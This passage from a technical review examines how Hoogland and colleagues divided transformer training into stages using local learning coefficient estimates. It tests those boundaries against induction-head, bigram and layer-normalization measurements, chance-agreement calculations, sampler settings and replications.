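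These curves would take much less computation than LLC estimates. The language model's estimates use 400,000 sequences per checkpoint and need a gradient for each sequence. If a gradient takes about three times as much computation as a prediction, measuring the loss on 10,000 sequences would take about 1/120 as much computation. All 500 checkpoints would take less than 2 GPU-hours, compared with about 200 for the LLC curve. The 10,000 sequences contain about 10 million tokens, so a group that makes up 1% of the tokens would have 100,000, enough to measure its average loss to within about 0.01 (own calculation).

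Choosing the groups of tokens is harder. Researchers who already suspect that a model is learning to repeat patterns can select tokens that complete a pattern. Without such a hypothesis, they could search for tokens whose losses change together, but among thousands of curves, some will bend near any given step by chance. To check for this, they could choose the groups on one half of the text and test them on the other. Researchers don't have to choose groups to estimate the LLC curve, although they do have to choose all the sampler settings.

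The loss can also be split by direction in weight space. If $g$ is the gradient and the weights move along a smooth path, the change in loss between two checkpoints is

$$\Delta\ell=\int g\cdot dw=\sum_i\int g_i\,dw_i.$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one weight, or of one direction if we use different perpendicular axes. The individual terms show changes that cancel in the total. For example, one attention head might be lowering the loss as it takes over the function of another head that is raising the loss.

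A researcher could approximate the integral by averaging the gradients at neighbouring checkpoints and multiplying by the change in the weights. The approximation can be checked by testing whether the parts add up to the measured change in loss, as they should. The check may fail in steep directions, where the weights can jump back and forth many times between checkpoints, so some parts of training might need more closely spaced checkpoints. The same gradients would also show whether the slope error in the LLC estimate changes during a stage (own suggestion).

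Neither kind of split can detect a change in degeneracy that leaves the predictions unchanged. Consider the loss

$$a^2(b_1^2+b_2^2+b_3^2),$$

where $a$ scales the effect of three other weights, much as a layer-normalization weight scales the signals that later weights use. At $a=1$ with every $b_i$ equal to zero, the loss is zero and the LLC is 3/2. If $a$ now shrinks to zero, the loss stays at zero the whole way and so does its gradient, but the LLC drops to 1/2 when $a$ reaches zero. No division of the loss by token or direction would show this, although the Hessian trace would fall smoothly from 6 to 0 (own calculation). Since many of the regression model's layer-normalization weights do shrink to zero during LR3 and LR4, a split loss could miss part of what happens in those stages.

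## How behavioural and structural measurements were used to confirm the boundaries

A boundary in the LLC curve is more convincing if the network changes in some recognisable way at the same training step. After dividing each run into stages, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in the model's behaviour (what it predicts for given inputs) and in its structure (its weights and attention patterns). These measurements don't use the LLC sampler, so a badly chosen step size or localization strength can't affect them.

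### Language model: bigrams, phrases and induction heads

| Measurement | What it records | Reported change | Boundary it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram score | Distance between the model's predictions and the frequencies of token pairs | Lowest near step 900 | 900 |
| Loss without positional embeddings | Loss after setting the position information to zero | Separates from the ordinary loss when LM1 ends | 900 |
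| Common n-gram score | Performance on common phrases relative to ordinary text | Improves in LM2 | 900 |
| Previous-token score | Attention from a token to the one before it | Starts to rise in LM3 in certain first-layer heads | 6,500 |
| Prefix-matching score | Attention from a repeated token back to its earlier appearance | Starts to rise in LM4 in two second-layer heads | 8,500 |
| In-context learning score | Loss late in a sequence minus loss early in it | Falls in LM4 | 8,500 and 17,000 |

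A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens. Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data, and compared these frequencies $\tilde q$ with the model's predictions $p$ at 5,000 fixed positions in the text. The bigram score is a cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$B = H(\tilde q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde q\,\|\,p).$$

The entropy $H(\tilde q)$ depends only on the data and is the lowest value the total can take. The second part is zero if the model predicts exactly the bigram frequencies and grows as its predictions move away from them.

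The score is lowest near step 900, about 0.3 nats above the floor. At that distance, the model assigns the tokens that usually come next about 26% less probability, as a geometric average, than the bigram frequencies do (own calculation), so it comes fairly close to predicting from the current token alone but never quite does. Later the score gets worse even though the loss keeps improving, because a model that uses earlier tokens no longer follows the bigram frequencies. The minimum is the step at which the gradual move towards the bigram frequencies balances the gradual move away from them. It is still the clearest event among the language-model measurements, because a turning point doesn't depend on a threshold.

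The positional embeddings are learned vectors that encode where each token is in the sequence. To find out when the model starts using them, Hoogland and colleagues set them to zero and measured the loss at 13 positions between 1 and 1,000. Zeroing the embeddings made a negligible difference at every position until the end of LM1, after which it increased the loss.

The embeddings had started to change before that. In a principal component analysis of the 1,024 position vectors, the largest component accounts for 2–3% of the variance at step 400, roughly 40–55% at step 800 and 94.2% at step 6,400. Much of the reorganization therefore took place before step 900, while it still had no measurable effect on the loss. A structural measurement can give an earlier date for the same development than a behavioural one.

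The bigram minimum and the gap in the loss both support the boundary at step 900, but together they are only slightly stronger evidence than either alone. A model that starts to use the order of earlier tokens will normally move away from the bigram frequencies at about the same time, regardless of how the LLC changes (own inference).

The n-gram score covers longer phrases. To list common ones, Hoogland and colleagues took the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an older language model, and split them into tokens from their own smaller vocabulary. An entry that splits into $n$ tokens is an n-gram, and they kept the first 1,000 for each $n$. The score is the loss at position $n$ of ordinary text divided by the loss on the last tokens of these n-grams. It rises only if the model improves more on common phrases than on text in general, so learning to use more context can't explain a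 rise by itself.

This score is better evidence of what the model learns in LM2 than of when the stage starts or ends. Hoogland and colleagues also didn't rule out other developments in LM2, such as learning skip n-grams, which are patterns with a gap. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* later describes LM2 as the stage where the model learns both n-grams and skip n-grams, and LM5 as the stage where it converges. It uses the five stages, with the same labels LM1 to LM5, as a backdrop for its plots and doesn't test the boundaries again.

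The next two scores track the circuit that continues repeated patterns. A first-layer head attends from each token to the previous one, and second-layer induction heads use the information it passes on. Hoogland and colleagues tested both kinds of head on random tokens, where the heads can't rely on ordinary phrases. The previous-token score is the average attention from the last token to the one before it, over 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 tokens. The prefix-matching score uses 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens in which a token A is followed by B in the first half and appears again in the second half.

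Their 2024 version defines the prefix-matching score as the attention from the second A to B in the main text, but as the attention from the second A to the first A in the appendix. An induction head attends to B, so anyone repeating the measurement should probably use the main text's definition (own inference).

The main behavioural or structural evidence for the boundary at step 6,500 is the start of the rise in previous-token attention, and the main evidence for the boundary at step 8,500 is the start of the rise in prefix matching. This evidence matters a great deal because both boundaries depend on the small dip in LM3 in the LLC curve. However, Hoogland and colleagues highlighted the heads that belong to the circuit at the end of training. Several other second-layer heads already attended more to the previous token in LM2, so the start at step 6,500 applies only to the highlighted heads.

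The in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over 100,000 sequences. A fall means that the model benefits more from a long context, but this can happen because it gets worse at predicting early tokens as well as because it gets better at predicting late ones. The fall in LM4 agrees with the timing of the induction heads. The score is less useful for dating the end of LM4 at step 17,000, because its curve levels off gradually and has no obvious end.

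Hoogland and colleagues used coloured text to show which predictions improved, such as the rest of the name "Dursley" after its first appearance. They combined stages LM3 and LM4 in this display, so it can't show whether there is a boundary between them.

One measurement puts the start of the induction circuit much earlier. For an induction head to use the output of a first-layer head, its weights must read from the directions into which that head writes. The K-composition score measures this overlap:

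$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F},$$

where $W_{OV}$ determines what the first-layer head writes, $W_{QK}$ determines where the second-layer head attends, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The heads that later become induction heads begin to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place well before any measurable change in outputs or attention.

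Using composition as the sign of the induction circuit would have dated the circuit's start to roughly step 900 instead of step 6,500. That date would also have matched an LLC boundary, but a different one. A match is therefore informative only if the researcher has said beforehand which boundary the measurement should match.

### Regression model: using the context and shedding weights

The regression model's hidden rules average to zero, so a model that ignores the context does best by always predicting zero. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the average squared prediction, which falls towards zero in LR1 and reaches its minimum of 0.1 slightly after the stage ends. The outputs have a variance of 4.125, so the predictions at the minimum are very small (own calculation). Like the bigram score, this curve has a true turning point, and it reasonably supports the boundary at step 1,000 despite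 the slight delay.

They also checked whether the model learns the average rule or just to output zero. To do this, they trained other models on fixed sets of rules, whose average is usually not exactly zero. At their closest, every model's predictions were nearer to the average rule's than to zero. These models had a higher peak learning rate and, by accident, lacked one matrix in their attention layers. The experiment supports the interpretation of LR1 but provides no evidence about when the stage ends.

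For in-context learning, Hoogland and colleagues compared the losses on the first, fourth and eighth examples in a sequence. The rules have four dimensions, so the gain from the first to the fourth example reflects how well the model locates the rule, and the gain from the fourth to the eighth how well it refines its guess despite the noise. In-context learning emerges in the first half of LR2. Early in that stage, the model improves on the first few examples and temporarily gets worse on later ones. The gain from later examples stabilizes near step 23,000, while the gain from early ones keeps growing until the end of training. Neither score supports a boundary at step 40,000, where the LLC curve has its highest peak.

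The next measurement uses inputs larger than those in training. Hoogland and colleagues drew them from $\mathcal{N}(0,gI)$ for various values of $g$ and divided the squared error by $g^2$. Dividing by $g^2$ makes sense if $g$ multiplies the inputs, but in the formula $g$ is their variance, which would scale them only by $\sqrt g$. The difference affects how unusual the inputs are. At $g=10^{1.5}$, they are 32 times their training size under the first reading and 5.6 times under the second (own calculation).

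From step 1,000 to about 4,000, the model's outputs on such inputs shrink quickly. Performance on moderately large inputs then recovers until about step 23,000. From there to about step 80,000, the predictions for extreme inputs move closer to zero. Between roughly 75,000 and 130,000, they move away from zero again, and performance gets worse for all $g$ above $10^{0.5}$. By LR5, performance is roughly constant. The model meanwhile keeps improving on unusually large rules, so the decline is specific to these inputs rather than a problem with unfamiliar tasks in general.

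| Change in the regression model | Approximate step | Nearest boundary | Ratio of the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on large inputs stop shrinking | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| Recovery on moderately large inputs ends | 23,000 | 40,000 | 1.7 |
| Predictions for extreme inputs start to move away from zero | 80,000 | 126,000 | 1.6 |
| Decline on large inputs ends | 130,000 | 126,000 | 1.03 |

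The ratios are this report's own calculations. Only the last change falls close to a boundary. If four steps were picked at random in log time between 100 and 500,000, at least one would fall within 10% of one of the four boundaries about 31% of the time (own calculation). This behaviour therefore gives little support to the boundary at step 126,000, although the decline on large inputs happens mostly within LR3.

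In the 2024 version, Hoogland and colleagues suggested dividing the regression stages further, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000. Two of these steps match the table closely. But the changes on large inputs were part of their evidence for the extra divisions, so the same changes can't confirm them.

The structural evidence consists mainly of layer-normalization weights that shrink to zero. The weights just before the output start to shrink towards the end of LR2, and most of them reach zero during LR3. In LR4, the collapse spreads to earlier layers, especially the layer normalization before the first attention block. Hoogland and colleagues use this spread to distinguish LR4 from LR3, but they also report that the weights in the earlier layers begin to change halfway through LR2, before the output weights do. The spread is therefore gradual, starting before step 126,000 and becoming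 conspicuous after LR3.

The training procedure does not penalize large weights in this model, so the collapse is a real tendency of the training process. The collapse could also plausibly explain the fall in the LLC estimate. When a layer-normalization weight becomes zero, the weights in the next layer that multiply the same component of the signal no longer have any effect. Hoogland and colleagues estimate that this lowers the LLC by half the number of those weights.

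This argument gives the direction of the change but hardly limits its size. One zero weight in the layer normalization before the first attention block can stop up to 192 other weights from affecting the output, 64 in each of the query, key and value matrices. Each of these contributes at most 1/2 to the LLC, so the LLC could fall by as much as 96, more than twice the total fall of 44.1 in LR4. But few weights contribute anywhere near 1/2. An LLC estimate of about 170 for 51,717 weights is an average of 0.003 each. At that rate, it would take about 70 zero weights to explain the fall in LR4, more than the 64 in that layer normalization (own calculation).

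Hoogland and colleagues caution that their argument holds only if the weights are exactly zero, and they say that establishing a link between the collapse and the LLC is beyond the scope of their paper. A more direct check would be to estimate the LLC for one part of the network at a time, as *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* does. If the collapse causes the fall in LR4, most of the fall should appear in the LLC of the weights that the collapse releases (own suggestion).

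Two further structural changes are harder to date. Towards the end of LR2, the token embedding partly loses one of its five dimensions, so the model stores inputs and outputs in nearly the same four-dimensional space. The weakest dimension then accounts for 2.9% of the signal's variance, compared with about 24% for each of the others. Hoogland and colleagues note that the LLC estimate starts to rise more slowly when this collapse begins, which makes the collapse the best structural sign of the approaching peak at step 40,000.

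Some attention heads also learn to attend to a single position regardless of the input. To measure this, Hoogland and colleagues compute the entropy of each head's attention, divided by its maximum possible value, and a separate score for how much the attention varies between inputs. The 2024 version describes the stages as closely matching the entropy curves, but gives no dates or tolerance. Three of the model's eight heads clearly develop this fixed attention, and only when they attend from output tokens.

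The end of LR4, at step 320,000, is the least supported boundary. The evidence for it is that the weights collapse during LR3 and LR4, and that Hoogland and colleagues found nothing significant in LR5. They also found nothing significant in LM5.

The failure to find a development in LM5 and LR5 makes the rest of the evidence somewhat more credible. A search flexible enough to find a development in any stretch of training should have found one in these stages too. This is not a strict test, because most things change slowly late in training, so there is less to find in the last stages.

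### Whether the checks are independent

The measurements share some data with the LLC estimates, because the sampler drew its batches from a set that includes the language model's validation text. But the two are computed separately, so a sampler error that created a false plateau couldn't make attention heads change at the same step.

Hoogland and colleagues had already divided the runs into stages when they chose what to measure and which attention heads to highlight. They were looking for changes that would show the division to be meaningful. In the 2024 version, they acknowledge that such measurements depend on knowing that a stage exists and something about its content.

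This problem affects the language-model scores less than the regression scores, because earlier interpretability work had already defined prefix matching and the in-context learning score, and had described how induction heads form. Hoogland and colleagues had much more freedom to choose measurements in the regression model, where they measured embeddings, positional encodings, layer normalization, attention patterns and several kinds of unusual input.

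When researchers can choose among many curves, some can match a boundary by luck. The language model has 16 attention heads with two scores each, which gives 32 curves. If every curve had one sudden change at a random time, at least one change would fall within 10% of step 6,500 about 63% of the time (own calculation). The true figure would be lower because the scores of different heads are related, and Hoogland and colleagues selected heads by their role in the circuit, not by when they changed. Still, the calculation shows why researchers should fix the rule for choosing heads before looking at their timing.

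Some researchers use structure to set the boundaries in the first place. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) divides the training of small list-sorting transformers into stages, using changes in the loss and in complexity measures such as the LLC, as well as patterns visible by eye in the attention weights. In a common sequence of stages, the two attention heads first handle overlapping parts of the vocabulary and later specialize. The paper considers placing boundaries only at the minima and maxima of the measures, which would still find the specialization stages but miss the stage of overlapping heads.

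That result suggests that a rule based on curves alone can miss a real change in structure. The changes on large inputs at steps 4,000, 23,000 and 80,000 may be further examples. Such a miss means that a stage can contain more than one development, but it doesn't invalidate the boundaries that the rule found. The mixed method of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* has a different drawback, since a researcher who uses attention patterns to choose the boundaries can't use the same patterns to confirm them.

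### Gradual changes have no fixed starting date

Most of the evidence for the language model's later boundaries is that some score starts to rise in a given stage. If the rise is gradual, when it starts depends on how large an increase the researcher requires.

Suppose a prefix-matching score follows an S-shaped curve in log time, completing 10% of its rise at step 8,500 and 90% at step 17,000, the exact boundaries of LM4. The same score completes 5% of its rise at about step 7,600, in LM3, and 1% at about step 5,800, in LM2 (own calculation). A researcher who reads the plot closely might therefore place the start of the rise in any of the three stages. Coloured bands marking the stages, like those in the plots of Hoogland and colleagues, may influence that choice.

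The midpoint of the rise is a more stable date. In this example it is at about step 12,000, and a small change in the definition barely moves it. But midpoints would be a stricter test for LM3, because that stage lasts only 2,000 steps. The previous-token score begins to rise in LM3, but much of the rise may take place in LM4.

### How often chance would produce the agreement

The table gives the probability that an event falls near at least one boundary by chance, which helps show how close a match has to be before it means much (own calculation). It assumes the event is equally likely to occur anywhere in log time, between steps 100 and 50,000 for the language model and between steps 100 and 500,000 for the regression model. An event is "within 10%" of a boundary if the later of the two steps is at most 1.1 times the earlier one, and "within 25%" if it is at most 1.25 times.

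| | Within 10% | Within 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, four boundaries | 12% | 26% |
| Regression model, four boundaries | 9% | 21% |
| Regression model, with the four extra divisions of 2024 | 18% | 41% |

A single match within 25% is therefore weak evidence, particularly if the researcher would have accepted any boundary. A chance match is much less likely if the researcher names the boundary in advance. The probability of landing by chance within 10% of a given language-model boundary is 3%, and within 25% it is 7%.

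Hoogland and colleagues usually report the stage in which a change begins, not the exact step, so it also helps to calculate how likely a randomly timed event is to fall inside each stage. For the language model, the probabilities are 35% for LM1, 32% for LM2, 4% for LM3, 11% for LM4 and 17% for LM5 (own calculation). The start of phrase learning could therefore easily fall in LM2 by chance. It is much less likely that the previous-token heads would start forming in LM3 and the induction heads in LM4 by chance, since two randomly timed events would fall that way only 0.5% of the time. The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, so it is fairer to assume that the induction heads come later, which raises the figure to about 1%.

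That is the best argument for the LM3 boundaries from the behavioural and structural measurements. But the 1% figure assumes that the researchers chose the heads and defined "start" beforehand. If the previous-token heads could reasonably be said to start anywhere between steps 5,000 and 10,000, the low probability of hitting LM3 gives little support for the boundaries.

### A fairer test

A better test would fix every choice before anyone compares the measurements with the LLC curve. The researcher would write down a list of measurements, the boundary or stage that each should match, and the tolerance. For the language model, the list might include these predictions (own suggestion):

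| Measurement | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Bigram score | Minimum within 10% of the boundary between LM1 and LM2 |
| Previous-token score of first-layer heads | 10% of the total rise completed during LM3 |
| Prefix-matching score of second-layer heads | 10% of the total rise completed during LM4 |
| In-context learning score | Midpoint of the fall during LM4 |

The rule for choosing heads also has to be specific. For example, the researcher could take the two first-layer heads and the two second-layer heads with the highest relevant scores at the end of training, regardless of their earlier curves. The list should also include the composition score, with the prediction that it starts to rise in LM3. The original run suggests that this prediction would fail, but leaving it out would hide that two reasonable measurements of the same circuit give very different dates.

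A program should find the dates, using the same smoothing and log time axis as for the LLC curve. The plateau rule works for the bigram score and for the regression model's average squared prediction, which both have minima. It doesn't work for a score that stays flat and then rises, because the slope is close to zero throughout the flat part, so the rule can't identify the step where the flat part ends. For such scores, the program should report when the smoothed curve has completed a fixed fraction of its total change.

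The precision of the dates depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues saved the language model every 10 steps but used every hundredth step for most of their analysis. At step 900, a gap of 100 steps is about 11%, so a tolerance of 10% requires the checkpoints saved every 10 steps. The regression model has 190 checkpoints for LLC estimation, 90 of them spaced evenly in log time. If these run from step 1 to the end, neighbouring ones near step 1,000 are about 16% apart (own calculation). A separate set of 5,000 checkpoints, used for the trajectory analysis, has one every 100 steps. It would give better dates for the behavioural scores but can't date the LLC boundary more precisely.

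The tolerance also has to be small enough to separate neighbouring boundaries. For example, an event at step 7,400 would be within 25% of the boundaries at both step 6,500 and step 8,500. To tell these two apart, the tolerance can't be more than about 14% (own calculation).

The researcher could estimate how many matches to expect by chance by shifting all four boundaries by the same amount along the log time axis, wrapping them round at the end, and counting the matches at each position. If the real position gives no more matches than most of the others, the agreement does little to confirm the boundaries. This test does not assume that events are spread evenly, and it preserves the spacing of the boundaries and the relations between the scores, both of which the simple probabilities above ignore.

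Such a test would be powerful even with few measurements. If four independent events each had to fall within 25% of their own boundary, three or more would do so by chance only about once in 700 tries (own calculation). The language-model scores aren't fully independent, so a chance success would be more likely than that. The researcher should choose the measurements on the run that Hoogland and colleagues describe in detail and test them on other runs. If a boundary comes earlier in one run than in another, the matching event should too, and coincidence in a single run can't produce that pattern.

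### Coincidence and cause

Hoogland and colleagues report that most of the stages coincide with significant changes in structure or behaviour, but they call this evidence preliminary and suggestive. Whether changes in degeneracy cause the other changes is outside the scope of their work. One version of their paper was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, but the published title replaces "Drives" with "and".

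The more cautious title fits the evidence better. Even if the changes in degeneracy and structure coincided exactly, the change in degeneracy could produce the new structure, the new structure could change the degeneracy, or the order in which the data become learnable could determine both. The collapse of the layer-normalization weights is an example of the second possibility, because that structural change is supposed to lower the LLC.

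An experiment could test whether the boundaries depend on the developments that researchers associate with them. For instance, a researcher could train the language model on text with most repeated phrases removed, which should delay or prevent induction heads from forming (own suggestion). If the boundaries at steps 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 also moved or disappeared, the induction circuit would be a much more convincing explanation for them. If they stayed in place, the present agreement in timing would look like a coincidence, and LM3 and LM4 would need another explanation.

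## Whether the stages reappear in other runs, models and estimators

The stage boundaries in the earlier tables come from one training run of each model, so they may reflect the random starting point rather than how such models learn. Hoogland and colleagues therefore trained each model with five random seeds and divided every run into stages.

### Five runs of each model

All five runs of the language model went through LM1 to LM4. In three of them, LM5 split into two stages, so those runs have six stages instead of five. The regression model went through LR1 to LR5 in all five runs, and the runs varied very little.

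This agreement makes it less likely that the boundaries are accidents of initialization, data order or sampling noise. If the small dip in LM3 were noise and each run had an even chance of showing one, all four additional runs would show it only about 6% of the time (own calculation). The additional language-model curves are noisier because they were estimated with fewer chains, which might explain why LM5 splits in only some runs.

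Hoogland and colleagues plot the curves for the other runs but don't list the steps where the stages begin and end, so the agreement they describe is more about the order of the stages than their timing. They write in one passage that the five regression runs differ in initialization and batch order, but in a passage on training that models share an initialization and differ in their tasks. The second passage may refer to other models, but if it applies to these five runs, they are less independent than they seem.

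Agreement between runs also can't rule out an error that every run shares. All five regression runs, for example, use the same learning-rate schedule, which may shrink the gradient during stage LR5 and so raise the estimate. Adding more seeds would reproduce that rise and make it look better established.

### Curvature in the language model

The step size could cause another shared error. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* estimates that the language model's curvature peaks at about 5,000 during training, although it is much smaller most of the time. In the quadratic model, the original sampler diverges above a curvature of 180. Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless report stable estimates, so the loss probably rises less steeply farther from the checkpoint, which would keep the chains from diverging. The chains could still overshoot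 in a high-curvature direction, and that direction could then add far more than 1/2 to the estimate (own inference). The figure of 5,000 is rough, since that part of the analysis appears to have used only three data samples.

The Hessian trace, measured with 100 data samples and 50 random vectors, shows the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4. It doesn't separate LM2 from LM3, and it keeps rising after LM4, when the LLC estimate has almost levelled off.

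As noted earlier, step-size error could have created the dip in LM3. When this error is small, it is proportional to the trace, which doesn't turn at step 6,500, so a small error is unlikely to have made the LLC curve turn there. It could still have influenced the curve at step 8,500, where the trace does change.

The researchers argue that the two methods are unlikely to share the same errors, because the trace uses second derivatives at one point and the LLC estimate uses gradients at many. But step-size error makes the LLC estimate partly follow the trace, so their agreement at step 8,500 is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent measurements would be (own inference).

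### The same checkpoints with other sampler settings

Hoogland and colleagues don't report repeating the whole division into stages with other sampler settings. An appendix to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* comes close, with new curves for the same training run, estimated with different settings and on many kinds of text. Wang, Hoogland and Murfet co-wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent replication.

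| | Original curve | Later curves |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\epsilon$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Inverse temperature $n\beta$ | 21.7 | 30 |
| Localization strength $\gamma$ | 100 | 200 |
| Chains | 20 | 4 |
| Draws per chain | 200 | 200 |
| Cutoff curvature $\gamma/n\beta$ | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Falling stage (LM3) | 6,500–8,500 | 5,500–8,000 or flat |

The cutoffs were calculated for this report. The later curves use a fifth as many chains, so they should also have about 2.2 times as much random noise, other things being equal.

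The coarse division into stages stays the same with data-refined estimates, in which the sampler uses the loss on a chosen dataset instead of the training data. Except for computer code, the new curves look like the original shifted up or down, which doesn't move the boundaries between stages.

LM3 is the exception. The fall flattens out for simple children's stories, human languages and programming languages, but runs from about step 5,500 to step 8,000 for the remaining datasets. By elimination, these include the Pile, the model's training corpus. The Pile curve would then be nearly a direct test of the sampler, since the model, checkpoints and source of the text are the same.

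In this comparison, LM3 starts about 15% earlier and ends about 6% earlier. In the trajectory analysis of the model's outputs, the marked point nearest the start of LM3 was at step 7,000. This is 8% after the original boundary but 27% after the new one, so the timing has less independent support (own calculation).

The researchers think the change in sampler settings explains these shifts better than the datasets do. They mention only the inverse temperature, which they say rose from 23 to 30, although the original paper lists 21.7. The localization strength also doubled and the number of chains fell, and any of these changes could have moved the boundaries. The description of the curves for scientific abstracts is also hard to reconcile with the new dates, because it says they keep falling for longer into LM4, which begins at step 8,500.

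If the researchers are right about the cause, modest changes to the sampler can move both boundaries of LM3; if not, the dip depends on which text the sampler uses. The flat curves for foreign languages and code are weaker evidence against LM3 than the shifted curves. Training on the Pile doesn't bring the model to a minimum of the loss on other text, so the error from the slope of the loss may be larger for that text (own inference).

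### Runs in which LM3 is missing

For the same study, the researchers trained three more language models the same way as the original. The runs were very similar overall, but in some the full-model LLC never fell, so there was no LM3. Hoogland and colleagues, by contrast, found LM3 in all five of their runs.

The disagreement could come from the different sampler settings or from the particular runs. Suppose that the two sets of additional runs don't overlap and that two of the three later runs lack LM3. If the settings made no difference, both missing cases would fall among the later three about 14% of the time (own calculation). There are too few runs to tell the explanations apart, but LM3 does not reliably appear in every combination of training run and sampler, even for this one architecture and dataset.

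### Curves for single attention heads

A full-model curve can hide changes that partly cancel. To separate them, the researchers used a weight-refined LLC, which varies only the weights in one part of the network. They ran the sampler separately on each of the language model's 16 attention heads.

The researchers classified the heads by their behaviour at the end of training. Two attend to the previous token, one attends to the current token and two are induction heads. The other eleven are multigram heads, which predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps between them. Heads of the same type have similar LLC curves, and a clustering algorithm sorted the heads into the same groups using only these curves. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye, which makes the match somewhat less impressive. When they applied the groups from the first run to the other three, most heads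 still fell into the right group.

The single-head curves support the end of LM2 better than they support LM3 as a whole. In every run, including those without LM3, the estimates for the multigram heads start to fall after LM2. Whether the full-model curve also falls may depend on how much the estimates for the other heads grow at the same time. A network's LLC isn't generally the sum of its heads' LLCs, but a hypothetical example that treats it as a sum illustrates the effect. If the LLCs of the multigram heads fell by 6 in total and those of the other heads rose by 5, the full-model LLC would fall by 1. If those of the other heads rose by 7 instead, the full-model LLC would rise by 1 and LM3 would disappear.

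The refined estimates also suggest what the model might be doing in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues had said only that the fall in the estimated learning coefficient might involve interaction between heads. To look for this interaction, the researchers who refined the estimates trained a one-layer model and computed the estimates on its predictions. These estimates mainly reflect the simple sequences that one layer can learn. From about LM3, they fall for multigram heads in the original model's first layer and rise for heads in its second.

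The researchers conclude that the first-layer heads start to forget some simple sequences and to help the second layer predict more complex ones. At step 8,500, for example, a first-layer head helps predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training a second-layer head does this instead. Another second-layer head closes brackets, and late in training it depends on the first-layer multigram heads for nested brackets but hardly at all for others.

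This explanation of why the estimate might fall is plausible, but it gives limited support to the stage boundaries. The researchers expected coordination between the layers to emerge around LM3 and looked for it there, but the composition scores between the two layers' multigram heads don't start to rise until LM4. The new circuit therefore seems to begin near the end of LM3 and develop mostly afterwards.

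### One layer instead of two

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model. At step 900, its predictions come closest to the bigram frequencies, it begins to benefit from position information, and its scores on common phrases suddenly start to improve. The same changes occur at step 900 in the two-layer model, where they mark the end of the first stage.

In the one-layer model, however, step 900 is the second boundary in the LLC curve. The estimate first appears to drop between steps 400 and 900, and Hoogland and colleagues didn't investigate why. They note that this resembles LM3, since in both models the drop comes before a noticeable bump in the loss.

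Step 900 is therefore a stable date for the change in behaviour, but the LLC curve divides the training before it differently in the two models. The two-layer model learns bigrams during its first stage, whereas the one-layer model's first stage ends at about step 400, while its bigram score is still improving. Bigram learning in the one-layer model therefore covers two stages, and the boundary between them has no interpretation so far. Stages in different models are better matched by what changes in the network than by their order.

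The drop may be a real change that the two-layer model doesn't show, or it may be an artifact of the sampler. The one-layer estimates used a step size of 0.003 and a localization strength of 300, each three times the two-layer value. In the quadratic model, these settings inflate the contribution of even the flattest directions by about 29%, compared with about 3% for the two-layer settings. The chains also diverge above a curvature of 48, compared with 180 for the two-layer settings (own calculation). A change in curvature between steps 400 and 900 could therefore distort the curve's shape.

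Estimating the first 1,500 steps of the one-layer curve again with the two-layer settings would help to explain the drop. The full curve took about 125 GPU-hours, so if it has a point every 100 steps, this rerun would take about 4 (own calculation). If the drop remained, the larger step size and stronger localization would no longer be the likely cause.

### Networks with a formula for the LLC

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives an exact LLC, under certain conditions, for a small network that learns to add two numbers modulo a prime $p$. The network has one hidden layer of $K$ units, each of which squares its input. Each unit has $2p$ input weights and $p$ output weights. Multiplying its input weights by a constant and dividing its output weights by the square of that constant leaves the function unchanged, so one of the $3p$ directions has no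 effect. Each of the others adds 1/2, which gives

$$\lambda = \frac{K(3p-1)}{2}.$$

Across runs with different values of $p$ and $K$, the estimated LLC at the end of training grows linearly with both, as the formula predicts.

This is a weaker test of the estimator than it may seem, because for $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$ the formula gives 80,896, only 0.6% below half the number of weights. An estimate that grew with network size would also pass, as would one that was always too high by the same factor (own calculation). In addition, the formula applies to a generic solution, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained network may have a lower LLC, for instance because several hidden units have become redundant.

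Their curves over training are more directly relevant to stage boundaries. The network shows grokking, or delayed generalization. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated LLC rises to a peak and then falls, while training accuracy barely changes and accuracy on new examples rises sharply. Accuracy on new examples can be used to date the change without the LLC, so this is good evidence that a falling estimate can accompany a real development that barely shows in the training loss. In LR3 and LR4, the estimate also falls while the loss stays nearly constant.

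The study does not derive that fall from its formulas, which give an LLC of about 2,800 to 27,100 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one. By these figures, the estimate would fall only if the trained network used fewer than about 344 of its 1,024 hidden units independently (own calculation). The figures for the two solutions aren't fully comparable, because the memorizing formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights.

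The curves don't test the plateau rule either. A peak in an average over 100 runs may not match the peak in any single run. The LLC also wasn't needed to find this peak, since the Hessian trace peaks before generalization too. The two measures diverge only later, when the LLC estimate keeps falling to a plateau and the trace begins to rise.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* applies the LLC to an agent that learns from rewards. The agent moves through a small grid towards a piece of cheese. In about a third of the episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The LLC describes the agent's regret instead of a prediction loss. Regret is the best possible average return minus the agent's own.

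The agent goes through three phases. At first it moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. Then it heads reliably to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it can. Finally it goes straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret drops quickly and the estimated LLC rises quickly, which fits the prediction that learning moves from simple policies to more complex ones.

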